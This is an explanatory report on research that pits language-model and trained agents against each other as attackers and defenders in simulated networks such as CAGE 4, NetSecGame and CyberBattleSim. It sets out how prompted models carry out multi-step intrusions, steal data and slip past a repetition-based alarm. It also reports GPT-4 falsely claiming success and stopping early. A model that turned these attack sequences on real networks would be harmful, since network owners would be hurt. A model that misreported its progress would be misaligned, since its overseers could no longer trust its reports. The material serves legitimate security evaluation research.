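# Language-Model Agents as Attackers and Defenders in Simulated Cyber Operations

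## The simulated networks, the players and how they are scored

Cyber operations are attacks on computer networks and the defence against them. Researchers who want to automate either side build simulated networks for their programs to practise on, because a working company network is unsuitable. In a simulation, one program plays the attacker, which usually starts with a foothold on a single machine and tries to spread. Another may play the defender, which reads alerts and cleans machines or cuts them off from the network. Attackers are called red, defenders blue, and simulated users doing ordinary work green.

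Most programs that play these games learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, over hundreds of thousands of moves. Since 2023, researchers have also used general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT, as players in the same networks. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives such a model a text description of the situation and carries out the action in its reply. A trained agent is one that learned its behaviour in the simulator.

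Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. The evidence that one could work comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, so the simulators' rules matter a good deal, including how long an action takes and what penalty it carries.

### The game as a decision problem

Researchers call a simulated environment of this kind a gym. At each step, an agent picks an action, the state of the network changes, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. The standard mathematical description of this process is the partially observable Markov decision process. The network's true state includes which hosts (machines) the attacker holds, how much control it has over each, and which firewalls are closed. The defender never sees this state, only alerts, some of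 which are false, and an attack may raise no alert at all. An episode is one complete game, from the opening position to a fixed last step.

Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, write this as a list of seven items, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R gives the reward, Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s) is the probability of observing o when the true state is s. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. A good policy is one with a high expected value of

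r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

summed to the end of the episode, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, tried three values and got the best results with 0.99. At that setting a penalty a hundred steps away weighs a little over a third of what it would weigh now.

The attacker has no symbol of its own in that list. P includes a scripted attacker's behavior as well as chance, so to a program learning the game, the attacker is a property of the network, much like a firewall. Changing the attacker changes P and gives the program a problem it never trained on.

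### CAGE 4

CAGE 4 is the most prominent gym in this literature. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, has run a series of public contests in automated defence called the CAGE Challenges, all on the CybORG simulator. The fourth ran from February to May 2024. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* sets out the rules. In the scenario, a military base flies reconnaissance drones and a hostile neighbour wants to ground them.

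The internet connects four networks. Two deployed networks, A and B, each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. The headquarters network has three zones, for public access, administration and offices. The contractor network has a single zone, from which the drones are controlled. Each zone has a random number of servers, from one to six, and user machines, from three to ten, so the layout changes between episodes. Five blue agents defend the deployed and headquarters networks, with one agent for each of the four deployed zones and one for the whole headquarters. No agent defends the contractor network, where red starts, and blue can never remove red from it permanently.

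For each host in its zone, a blue agent gets two yes-or-no entries, one for a malicious process and one for a malicious connection. It also gets the mission phase, the current state of the firewalls, the state they should be in, and an eight-bit message from each of the other four agents. With nine subnets and sixteen host slots, that makes 1 + (3 × 9 + 2 × 16) + 4 × 8 = 92 numbers. The headquarters agent watches three subnets and gets 210 numbers. Neither list includes an entry for whether the attacker is actually on a machine.

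Actions take time, and once an agent has chosen one it cannot cancel it. These are the blue ones:

- Monitor runs by default and collects alerts.
- Analyse takes two steps and looks more closely at one host.
- DeployDecoy takes two steps and sets up a fake service on a host. Legitimate users never touch it, so any visitor is an attacker.
- Remove takes three steps and stops malicious processes, but fails if the attacker already has root access, meaning full administrative control of the host.
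- Restore takes five steps and resets the host to a known good state. It always works, and the machine is out of use in the meantime.
- BlockTraffic and AllowTraffic take one step each and close or open the way between two zones.

Red attacks in five stages: discovery, scan, compromise, root access and impact. It first finds out which hosts exist in a zone. Then it scans a host for services, either fast, with a 75 per cent chance of raising an alert, or slowly, over three steps, with a 25 per cent chance. An exploit takes four steps and, if it works, gives red user-level access. Getting root access takes two more steps. Red can then use Impact, which disrupts a service on the host, or DegradeServices, which makes users' work on that host fail more often. Each action takes two steps.

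The standard attacker is a script that picks a host, looks up how far it has got there, and draws its next action from a fixed table of probabilities, which Rice and colleagues reproduce. For example, with root access on a host in a zone it has not yet surveyed, it chooses further discovery half the time, Impact a quarter of the time and DegradeServices a quarter of the time. Unlike a typical human attacker, the script does not respond to what the defenders do, except that a host they have cleaned goes back to an earlier stage.

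Green users sit on every host. They do local work or contact a server, and now and then one of them opens a phishing email and lets a new red agent in. Ordinary activity also sets off a false alert about one time in a hundred. Reward in CAGE 4 consists of penalties, most of which arise when these users cannot work, and the size of a penalty depends on the zone and the phase of the mission. In Phase 1 all missions have the same low priority. Phase 2A puts deployed network A first, and Phase 2B network B. Some of the prices from TTCP's rules show how far this goes:

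| Zone and event | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Zone A, local work fails | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Operational Zone A, red impact or access | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Restricted Zone A, a user cannot reach a service | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Headquarters, red impact or access | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Contractor network, a user cannot reach a service | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The five defenders share one total reward, which is at best zero. A contest score is the mean of that total over 100 episodes of 500 steps each. The two best-known trained defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have published scores of −193.68 and −129.53. These scores are somewhat noisy, and they include a one-point penalty for each Restore, although the published reward tables omit this penalty.

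A defender can score badly in this game even if no attack succeeds. If it restores machines at every alert, users lose access to them and the team loses points. The team also loses points if the defender closes a firewall that must be open in the current phase.

### Four other gyms

CAGE 2 is smaller and older, and many researchers still use it because one defender is easier to study than five. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe it from the organisers' side. The network has three subnets and thirteen hosts, and it serves a factory. Red begins with root access on one user machine and heads for an operational server in the third subnet. A single blue agent chooses at each step from 145 actions, so the gym does have an active defender. There are three scripted attackers. B-line has the network map in advance and takes the shortest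 route to the server. Meander has no map and takes over each subnet before it moves to the next, and Sleep does nothing at all, as a check on defenders that see attackers everywhere. The reward at each step is

−0.1(h − 1) − s − c − 10i

where h is the number of user hosts on which red has root access and s the number of servers. The term c is 1 if blue used Restore, i is 1 if red carried out Impact on the operational server, and the subtracted 1 stands for red's first machine, which blue cannot clean. The top entry in the contest lost about 3.5 points per game over 30 steps against B-line, and about 16.6 over 100 steps against Meander. The original code also has bugs. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found decoys under the wrong label, attacks that defenders could not see, and root-level penalties that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered. They released a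 repaired version, and scores from the two need not agree.

NetSecGame focuses on the attacker, who succeeds by finding data in a network and getting it out. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) list it in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* among the first of these environments to receive a language-model agent, an attacker that Rigaki and colleagues built. In those early experiments, the attacker faced little or no active defence.

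Microsoft's CyberBattleSim is also an environment for training attackers. The attacker has three types of action: exploit a weakness on a machine it controls, exploit one on another machine, or connect to a machine with stolen credentials. The built-in defender picks machines at random and wipes them, with a fixed chance of success, and does not learn. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) adds a defender that can learn. It can wipe machines, stop and start services, and block and allow traffic, and its reward is the attacker's reward with the sign reversed. It also receives a list of infected machines, so its task is much easier than that of a defender in CAGE 4. An experiment in CyberBattleSim may therefore use either the random defender or the learning one, which are very different opponents.

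Cyberwheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is attractive because it can simulate large networks. Doppalapudi and colleagues ran it with 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts, and *Trident* (2026) reports a capacity of more than 100,000. The attacker is again a script. Its steps, in order and with the points the defender loses for each, are ping sweep (1), port scan (2), discovery (5), lateral movement (10), privilege escalation (20) and impact (50). The defender can place a decoy, isolate a host or do nothing. It earns bonuses, such as 15 points for diverting the attacker into a decoy, and loses 10 points for isolating a clean machine. A Cyberwheel score can therefore be positive and should not be compared with a CAGE score.

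Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) write in *The MAL Simulator* that Cyberwheel's defenders can only add and remove decoys, but the Cyberwheel defender of Doppalapudi and colleagues can also isolate hosts. The gym is highly configurable, so its rules can differ between experiments. Doppalapudi and colleagues also split their defender into two levels. A planner chooses a subnet every five steps, and an executor chooses each action within that subnet.

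### How a policy learns

Almost every trained agent in these gyms learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent's policy is a neural network that takes in numbers describing the observation and outputs a probability for each available action. At the start of training, the agent chooses its actions almost at random.

Training goes in rounds. In each round, the agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy and records every observation, action and reward. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward usually follows from a given situation. For each recorded action, PPO compares the reward that followed with the critic's prediction. It makes the action more probable in similar situations if the reward was higher than predicted, and less probable if it was lower. The agent then discards the batch and starts the next round with the adjusted policy.

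The word "proximal" refers to a limit on each adjustment. Suppose the old policy chose Restore in some situation with probability 0.10, and the batch makes Restore look good. PPO uses the ratio of the new probability to the old. With a common setting of the limit, raising that ratio above 1.2 brings no further gain, which here means a probability of 0.12. A lucky batch can therefore change the policy only a little, which is an advantage in a game with this much chance. Rigoni and colleagues found that PPO-based methods did better in CAGE 4 than the two alternatives they tried.

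The defenders trained by Kunz and colleagues needed at least 300,000 steps of play before they consistently avoided losing the game by taking too much of their own network offline. A human administrator would know to avoid this without practice.

KEEP is the trained defender that most CAGE 4 experiments use for comparison. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) describe its design in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Most earlier defenders took the network as a fixed list of numbers, in which each position always referred to the same machine. KEEP takes it as a graph, in which hosts, connections, files and subnets are nodes and edges join related nodes. A graph neural network computes a short numerical summary of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, plus a summary of the whole network. The policy then applies the same calculation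 to every host to get a probability for each action on that host. Decisions about traffic between two subnets work the same way, on edges. The policy can therefore handle extra machines without new training, which matters because CAGE 4 changes its layout every episode. Five copies, one for each blue agent, learned separately with PPO. KEEP finished fifth in the contest and first among the entries that did not rely on hand-written rules.

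H-MARL Expert, by Singh and colleagues, divides a blue agent's work into parts, such as investigating the network and recovering hosts, and trains a separate sub-policy for each with PPO. A rule written by hand chooses which sub-policy acts at each decision. Singh and colleagues also built a variant that learns this choice, but H-MARL Expert has the better published score. When someone reports that reinforcement learning beat a language model in CAGE 4, part of the advantage may therefore have come from a security engineer's judgement, built into the hand-written rule.

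### How a language model takes a seat at the table

A language model reads and writes text, but CybORG uses vectors and action objects, so code called the scaffold connects the two. It formats observations for the model, stores any memory, and checks the model's replies.

Castro and colleagues' scaffold for CAGE 4 is a simple example. At each step, it turns the simulator's output into a short text with the agent's name, the mission phase, the last action and whether it succeeded, messages from the other agents, and a list of suspicious activity. This text follows a fixed set of instructions that assign the model the role of a cybersecurity expert, define each action, and show a few correctly formatted answers. The model must reply in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, with one action and a reason for it. If the parser cannot read the reply, it logs an invalid action and the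 agent does nothing for that step.

When Castro and colleagues left out the definition of Remove, the model's replies used the word to mean disconnecting the host from the network. That is a reasonable reading, but it is wrong in CybORG. A trained agent cannot make this error, because it selects Remove as a numbered output and learns what that output does from what happens after choosing it in training.

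A trained policy chooses from a list of actions, and designers can remove those that make no sense at the moment, but a language model can name a host that does not exist or wrap a sensible decision in broken formatting. In the CAGE 4 scaffold, the agent loses a step when it gives an invalid reply. CyberBattleSim originally crashed on invalid actions, so Kunz and colleagues added a layer that catches them, does nothing and can subtract a penalty. A language model's poor score may therefore come from poor judgement about security or from invalid replies, and telling which requires a count of the invalid replies.

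Castro and colleagues also left the reward out of the instructions, which do not mention a game, a simulation or a score. They wanted to see how the model would respond to a realistic incident. That choice is defensible, but it means that the trained agent learned from a scoring rule that the language model was never given. Each step sends the model only the instructions and the current observation, so it receives none of its own history beyond the last action. Other researchers give the model the goals or a memory, which changes what the comparison between the two agents measures.

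### One turn, played twice

The following turn is invented but uses the rules and point values of CAGE 4. The mission has reached Phase 2A, and the blue agent for Operational Zone A sees an alert for a malicious process on one user machine. Suppose the alert is correct and the attacker has user access but not yet root, although the agent cannot know either.

Analyse would take two steps and might resolve the uncertainty. Remove would take three steps and leave the machine in use, but escalation to root takes only two, so a Remove started at the same time as the escalation would finish one step too late and fail. Restore works whether or not the attacker has root, but it puts the machine out of use for five steps, in the one zone where each failed piece of work now carries a 10-point penalty.

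KEEP first updates its graph by attaching an alert to the node for this machine. Its neural network then computes its summaries and outputs probabilities for the possible actions, for example 0.55 for Restore on this machine, 0.25 for Remove, 0.10 for Analyse, and the rest spread over everything else. The agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities and gets Restore. It can then do nothing else for five steps. During that time the machine's user tries to work twice and fails, which loses the team 20 points. The team loses another point for using Restore, for a total loss of 21.

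Whether Restore was a good move depends on what usually happens without it. The defender loses 10 points each time an attacker with root access in this zone completes Impact, and the attacker can repeat this until it is evicted. If this turn were part of a training run, PPO would compare the loss with the critic's prediction. If the critic had predicted a loss of 40 from here, a loss of 21 would be better than predicted, and PPO would make Restore slightly more probable the next time a node looked like this one. KEEP has no concept of downtime or of a drone mission, but training has adjusted its weights based on the losses in many similar situations.

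Suppose a language model is in the same position. The scaffold gives it a prompt stating that the mission is in Phase 2A, that the last action was Monitor and succeeded, and that a certain host has a malicious process. The model replies with a JSON object that names Restore and the host. It might give the reason that the machine shows signs of compromise and that restoring it is certain to remove the attacker. The parser finds a legal action and a real host and passes the order on. On the following steps the status line reads "in progress". The same user fails to work twice, and the team loses the same 21 points. If the model had misspelled the host's name, the agent would have slept instead, giving the attacker another step to work towards root access.

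The two turns look identical from outside, but the choices came from different sources and the losses have different effects afterwards. The language model's choice drew on what people have written about incident response, where restoring a compromised machine from a clean image is ordinary good advice. That writing doesn't include the 10-point penalty for an idle user in Operational Zone A. Losing 21 points doesn't change the model, so it will respond to the next alert in the same way unless the scaffold gives it a record of what happened.

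### Practice against general knowledge

A trained policy has practised on this network, or on networks from the same generator, against this kind of opponent and under this scoring rule. A prompted model is a language model given instructions but no training on the task, so it has only general knowledge to draw on. One would expect the trained policy to do better under the conditions it practised in, so comparing the two is more interesting when the network or the opponent changes.

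Trained policies can fail badly when the attacker or the simulator's setup changes. King and colleagues tested the winning CAGE 2 defender, which has one specialist for each scripted attacker and chooses between them, against versions of those attackers that did nothing on about half their turns. Slower attackers should be easier to stop, but the defender's score fell by 1,982 per cent in the worst case, and it chose the wrong specialist against the slowed Meander attacker. King and colleagues also changed the order in which the simulator lists the hosts. The score of one of their own designs, which had depended on that order, dropped from about −57 to −1,951, hardly better than random play. Nyberg and colleagues found that their trained defenders did much worse when a trained attacker replaced the scripted ones.

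Reinforcement learning does not always produce brittle defenders. King and colleagues also built two designs that apply the same calculation to every host, one of which KEEP uses, and their scores changed by less than two per cent when the host order changed. Against the slower attackers, even the design that depended on host order roughly held its score or improved on it. A better representation of the network can therefore provide, without using language, some of what people hope to get from a language model's general knowledge. A language model has almost certainly read about many kinds of attackers, but nothing in this report so far shows that such reading enables it to stop an intrusion while incurring a penalty at each step. Experiments are needed to measure how much general reasoning helps compared with practice, and whether the answer changes when the opponent departs from its scripted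 behaviour.

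## Untrained language-model attackers on networks with little or no defence

In the earliest experiments of this kind, the language model was the attacker. *Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukàš and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, as attackers in two simulated networks. Neither had been trained on the task, while some of the agents they competed with had trained for 50,000 games. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so their win rates are now only of historical interest. But later experimenters kept much of the set-up, and the effect of adding a defender is still instructive.

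### Stealing data in NetSecGame

Rigaki and colleagues built NetSecGame for this study. It simulates a small company with five servers on one subnet and office machines on another, with one office machine in the "small" scenario and five in the "full" scenario. The attacker starts with control of an office machine and its own server on the internet, and it wins by copying a particular piece of data to that server.

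The attacker has five actions. ScanNetwork finds the hosts in a subnet, and FindServices lists the programs a host offers to other machines. ExploitService takes over a host through one of those programs. FindData searches a host the attacker controls, and ExfiltrateData copies that data to another controlled host. The attacker loses one point per move and earns 100 for winning, with no reward for partial progress. After each move, it sees lists of the networks, hosts, services and data it has found, and of the hosts it controls. These lists can take about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ different forms in the small scenario and 2.3 × 10²² in the full one.

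The defender is optional and follows a fixed rule. It sees every move the attacker makes but can only raise an alarm, which ends the game and costs the attacker 50 points. For each type of action, the rule tracks the total so far, the number in a row, and the share among the last few moves. Above certain thresholds, a random draw decides whether the alarm goes off. Searching the same host or exploiting the same service too many times always sets it off. If one move both completes the theft and triggers the alarm, the attacker loses.

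Rigaki and colleagues tried several scaffolds for the language models. The simplest sends one prompt per move, containing the rules, the current lists, the most recent actions and an example of each action in the right format. The best one, ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), uses two prompts per move. In response to the first, the model goes through the objects in the current state and works out which actions apply to each. The second prompt includes that answer and the recent actions, and the model replies with a single move. The scaffold checks that the move is valid, carries it out, and records in the memory whether it changed anything. This record helps because the game gives the same reward for a useful move as for a wasted one.

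In the small scenario with no defender and a limit of 60 moves, GPT-4 with ReAct won all 30 of its games. GPT-3.5 won a third of its games with ReAct and none with the single prompt, mostly because it kept repeating actions even though the prompt included its past ones. Rigaki and colleagues therefore built a version of the single-prompt agent that raises the model's temperature, a setting for how random its output is, whenever it starts to repeat. This change increased GPT-3.5's win rate from 0 to 27 per cent but reduced GPT-4's from 100 to 43 per cent.

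Eight people with varying knowledge of security also played the small scenario, in 22 sessions, and needed 17.7 moves on average. GPT-4's average with ReAct works out at about 17 moves, which is respectable for a program that had never seen the game. However, the comparison was informal, and some of the people improved as they played.

### The alarm reverses the ranking

GPT-4 had three competitors. One chose at random among the valid actions, and another did the same but never took the same action twice. The third used Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning than PPO. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each move it corrects the entry:

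Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α scales each correction, and γ discounts later rewards as before. The agent trained for 50,000 games in each scenario.

These are the percentages of games won with a limit of 60 moves:

| Attacker | Small, no defender | Small, defender | Full, no defender | Full, defender |
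|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.2 | 3.0 | 19.4 | 2.2 |
| Random, no repeats | 54.8 | 16.3 | 41.3 | 9.6 |
| Q-learning | 67.4 | 78.0 | 58.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 100 | 83.3 | 100 | 50.0 |

Without a defender, GPT-4 is clearly the best attacker. The small game is fairly easy, though, since an agent that knows nothing about security wins more than half the time just by not repeating itself. With a tighter limit of 30 moves, GPT-4's win rate fell to 80 per cent, still the best result.

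With the defender switched on in the full scenario, GPT-4 won 15 of its 30 games, set off the alarm in 13 and ran out of moves in 2. Q-learning did better. Rigaki and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes scanned every host for services before going further. This explores the network thoroughly, but it also produces a long run of one type of action, which is what the defender's rule counts.

The Q-learning agent won more often with the defender than without it. Rigaki and colleagues think the agent learned from the alarms to avoid repetition, which fits the rewards. Without a defender, the agent loses one point for a wasted move and has little reason to stop making them. When a defender is present, it can lose 50 points and the game by repeating itself. An agent that learns from its losses can therefore learn from a fixed opponent, but GPT-4 started every game afresh and could not.

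The prompts included an instruction not to repeat actions but no mention of a defender, so GPT-4 had no reason to avoid detection when it won 50 per cent of its games. Warning it that a defender was watching for repetitive behaviour would have tested its reasoning better, but Rigaki and colleagues did not report such a test. The sample of 30 games is also small. With 15 wins, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 33 to 67 per cent, so the gap to Q-learning in the full scenario is probably real, but the five-point gap in the small scenario could easily be chance.

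*Prompt. Exploit. Repeat* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports a best result of 53.3 per cent in the hardest defended scenarios. It describes the language-model agents as outperforming conventional trained ones, but that result is well below the 71 per cent that Q-learning reached in the original full scenario.

### The same network with new addresses

The comparison favoured Q-learning in one respect. The Q-learning agent had the same network addresses in every game because it could not cope with new ones, while GPT-4 faced new addresses each time. Some of the same researchers later tested the effect of changing addresses in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026). They made six versions of a NetSecGame network like the full scenario, differing only in their addresses. The trained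 agents practised on five versions, and all agents then played the sixth, with a limit of 100 moves and no defender. The language model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, with a ReAct scaffold and a memory of ten actions.

The language model won 250 of 263 games (95.1 per cent). A random agent won 6 per cent, and most of the agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than that. One of these trained agents, which used a text encoder to turn the game state into numbers, won every game on the five practice networks and none on the sixth. When Lukáš and colleagues plotted its encodings, the same situations under four address ranges formed four separate clusters, so the encoder represented a renumbered network as a different one. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports that this agent also won no games on a familiar network.

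A language model reads the addresses anew at each turn and uses them only as names, so renumbering hardly affects it. A trained agent can have the same advantage if its designers replace each address with a description of the host, such as whether the attacker controls it and which services it offers. Lukáš and colleagues built a Q-learning agent this way, and it won 65.5 per cent of its games on the new network after 331,000 training games. Another agent, which could practise briefly on the new network before its test, won 40 per cent. Much of the gap between the language model and the weakest trained agents therefore comes from how those agents represent the network, as with the CAGE 2 defenders that depended on host order.

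The 95 per cent is also weak evidence about the best that training could achieve. Two of the failed agents won only 25 and 35 per cent of their games even when they trained and played on the same network, so they were weak to begin with. Lukáš and colleagues warn that the agents had different amounts of computing power and outside help. They tested only one held-out set of addresses, and they acknowledge that their experiment does not cover adaptive defenders.

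In 12 of its 13 losses, the language model got stuck in a loop of invalid actions until it ran out of moves. The 2023 agents had also given invalid replies. GPT-3.5 and some open models proposed scanning addresses that did not appear in the current state, or sending out data that did not exist. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes added so much explanation to an action that it no longer fit the required format. Rigaki and colleagues also found that a typo or a change of word order in the prompt could alter the results. They later fine-tuned a smaller model, Hackphyr, for this game.

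### CyberBattleSim as a text game

Rigaki and colleagues' second network was the "chain" in CyberBattleSim, where an attacker moves through a line of ten machines. At each machine, a local exploit reveals the credentials the attacker needs to connect to the next. GPT-4 with a single prompt reached the end in all ten of its games, in 31 moves on average. A deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, also won every time after 50 training games. It averaged 22.3 moves, against a minimum of 22. Random agents never finished within 100 moves.

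In early trials, the GPT-4 agent sometimes found every machine except the last, reported success and would not continue. Rigaki and colleagues solved this by falsely telling it that the network had more than 20 computers. This solution depends on the experimenters knowing where the model would stop too early.

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) turned CyberBattleSim into a standard test for many models. Despite its name, DefenderBench includes an attack task, in which a wrapper converts the simulator into a text game. At the start, the model receives its goal and the format of the three attacker actions. After each action, the game returns text describing the result and the part of the network discovered so far. The model also sees the full history of its actions and their results, and has 100 moves to take over every machine.

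The test has two networks: a chain of 12 machines, and a capture-the-flag network with a less regular layout, where the next step is harder to guess. Zhang and colleagues call their measure the "winning rate", but it is the share of machines taken, so 50 per cent means half the network and could go with no complete victories at all. They averaged five runs for each model. A selection of the results, in per cent:

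| Attacker | Chain | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 19.4 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.8 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| o1-preview | 16.7 | 16.6 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 56.7 |
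| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 100 | 76.7 |

The lowest score on the chain was 8.3 per cent, or one machine in twelve, so the model took no machines beyond its starting point. Several models did worse than random choice, including o3 on the capture-the-flag network. A language model can get stuck, whereas random choice keeps trying different things.

On the chain, Llama 3.3 70B was also the fastest of the four models that took the whole network, averaging 26.5 moves against 43 to 57 for the Claude models. Yet it took only a third of the capture-the-flag network, which only Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed every time, in about 75 moves. Success on the regular chain poorly predicted success on the irregular capture-the-flag network. That finding should last longer than the scores themselves, because these models are all well behind today's best.

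More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Zhang and colleagues added a step in which the model thinks before choosing an action, much as ReAct does. GPT-4o's average over the two networks rose from 56.3 to 73.3 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 61.1 to 44.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse on the capture-the-flag network in its thinking mode. Some of these differences may be noise, since each model had five runs.

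DefenderBench compares language models only with a random attacker, so its results can rank the models but cannot show whether any of them outperforms a trained attacker. CyberBattleSim's code has also been public since 2021, so the models' training data may include information about these networks.

### Why these games suit a prompted model

A good attacker finishes these games in 20 to 75 moves, so a complete record of the game can fit into a prompt, and DefenderBench supplies one. The steps also follow the order given in any introduction to network intrusion: find machines, find a weakness, get in, look for something valuable and move on. A language model has read this order many times, whereas a Q-learning agent has to discover it by trial and error, and in NetSecGame it is rewarded only at the very end.

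The feedback from these environments also helps the attacker. In Rigaki and colleagues' NetSecGame experiments, every valid action succeeded, and no action removed anything from the attacker's lists of hosts, services and data. The model could therefore work from the current lists without checking whether earlier entries were still true. In CyberBattleSim, the text after a successful exploit can contain the credentials needed for the next move.

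A real defender could clean a machine the attacker was using, close the route to a server or plant a decoy, and the attacker would then have to notice that its picture of the network was out of date. NetSecGame's alarm does none of these things, and an attacker can beat it by varying its actions, without knowing what the defender wants or will do next. These experiments show that a language model can put together a multi-step attack on a network it has never seen, which was far from obvious in 2023, but they cannot show whether it would recover after losing a foothold or change its plan when an opponent works out what it is doing.

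Kunz and colleagues measured how much a defender's absence can help trained attackers on CyberBattleSim's capture-the-flag network. Two attackers that had trained without a defender each scored about 320 points over 2,000 steps when no defender was present. Against trained defenders, the same attackers scored between 99 and 138. Those defenders had a list of infected machines, and without it they would presumably have lowered the attackers' scores less.

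The kind of defender also matters. When Kunz and colleagues used one that acted at random, the attacker's score fell even further, to about 73, because the defender took so much of its own network offline that it forfeited the game after about 140 steps, leaving the attacker little time to score. A prompted model's 100 per cent on an undefended network could fall in either way, and only games against competent defenders, which later researchers have run, can show by how much.

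## Language-model and trained defenders side by side in CAGE 4

A defender in CAGE 4 has a harder job than the attackers in those games because it acts on unreliable alerts and loses points for disrupting users. Castro and colleagues were the first to put language models into a defending team there, and tested KEEP, the graph-based trained defender, against the same attackers. The trained team lost about 500 points per game, and the language models lost about 2,500. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the teams differed in much more than how they chose actions.

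### Teams, attackers and models

Castro and colleagues compared four teams. In the first, all five blue agents did nothing, as a no-defence baseline. In the second, one language model ran all five agents, each with its own observations. In the third, KEEP ran all five. In the fourth, four KEEP agents defended the deployed networks and a language model defended headquarters, the largest area any agent defends.

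Castro and colleagues used a version of KEEP that they had retrained with their own message format, because the contest entry ignored the messages that CAGE 4 lets defenders exchange.

The attackers were the standard script and four variants that Singh and colleagues designed. One variant scans quickly and noisily, and another slowly and quietly. The third concentrates on Impact and the fourth on degrading services users rely on. None of them adapts to the defence. Each experiment consisted of two games of 500 steps.

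Castro and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o3-mini, as well as DeepSeek-V3. They favoured light models to reduce running time, and chose the fastest, GPT-4o-mini, for the all-language-model team. Even so, a run with that team took 78 minutes on average, about 104 times as long as the 45 seconds KEEP needed, not counting KEEP's training. That is a second or two per decision, which would be fast enough for most real incidents. But such long runs make experiments slow and expensive, which is probably why they ran only two games of each kind.

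### The eight-bit message

Each blue agent sees only its own part of the network. CAGE 4 lets it broadcast eight bits per step to the others but does not define what they mean, so Castro and colleagues devised this layout:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Bit *j* is 1 if the sender has detected malicious activity coming from agent *j*'s network |
| 5 and 6 | Worst compromise in the sender's own network: 00 for none, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, 10 for user-level access, 11 for administrator access |
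| 7 | 1 if the sender is waiting for an action to finish |

An agent sends 10000101 if it has detected an attack from agent 0's network, has an intruder with user-level access on one of its own hosts, and is halfway through a Remove action. The other agents learn that two networks are affected, but not which hosts.

The language model received these messages as lists of ones and zeros and sometimes misread them. In several cases it mistook a message from agent 3 for one from agent 4, and it also misread levels of compromise. If the scaffold had turned each message into a sentence that named the sender, it would probably have prevented many of these mistakes. KEEP takes the bits as numerical inputs, so it doesn't have to interpret them as text.

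Castro and colleagues conclude that the agents communicated effectively. The language model cited other agents' warnings as its reason for using Remove or blocking traffic, so the messages seem to have had some influence. But the researchers didn't test a team without messages, so it is unclear whether the messages improved the defence.

### The scores

Averaged over the attackers, the GPT-4o-mini team scored −2,547.2 (standard deviation 498.8) and the KEEP team scored −493 (standard deviation 95.9). The gap of about 2,000 points is too large to be chance, even with so few games. The −493 is not comparable with KEEP's published −193.68, because the training, the messages and most of the attackers were different. Rice and colleagues point out that the comparison between the two teams applies only within one experimental set-up.

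KEEP's score changed little from one attacker to another, which is encouraging because some trained defenders cope badly with a new opponent. However, these attackers are all variations on one script. Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher variation that gains root access faster and keeps returning to machines it already controls. The score of KEEP's released version fell from about −187 to −1,116 against it.

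Against the attacker that concentrates on Impact, the language models did worse than the team that slept, but this is one of the least certain results. In Rice and colleagues' games against the standard attacker, a sleeping team's score had a standard deviation of about 1,340 points between games, so an average over two games is a poor estimate of the baseline.

In the mixed team, o3-mini lost the fewest points and took the longest. o1-mini lost the second fewest, followed by GPT-4o-mini and then DeepSeek-V3. Both o3-mini and o1-mini reason at length before replying. This is only a rough ranking of the models' ability, since four KEEP agents shared the same reward and did much of the defending. The ranking does show that the model behind the −2,547.2 score was one of the weaker ones available. Castro and colleagues did not report a team of five o3-mini agents.

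The researchers had chosen the prompt in an earlier trial, in which one language-model agent joined four agents that followed CAGE 4's default strategy. They compared three prompts. The first contained only instructions, the second added examples of correct answers, and the third also gave the model the role of a cybersecurity expert.

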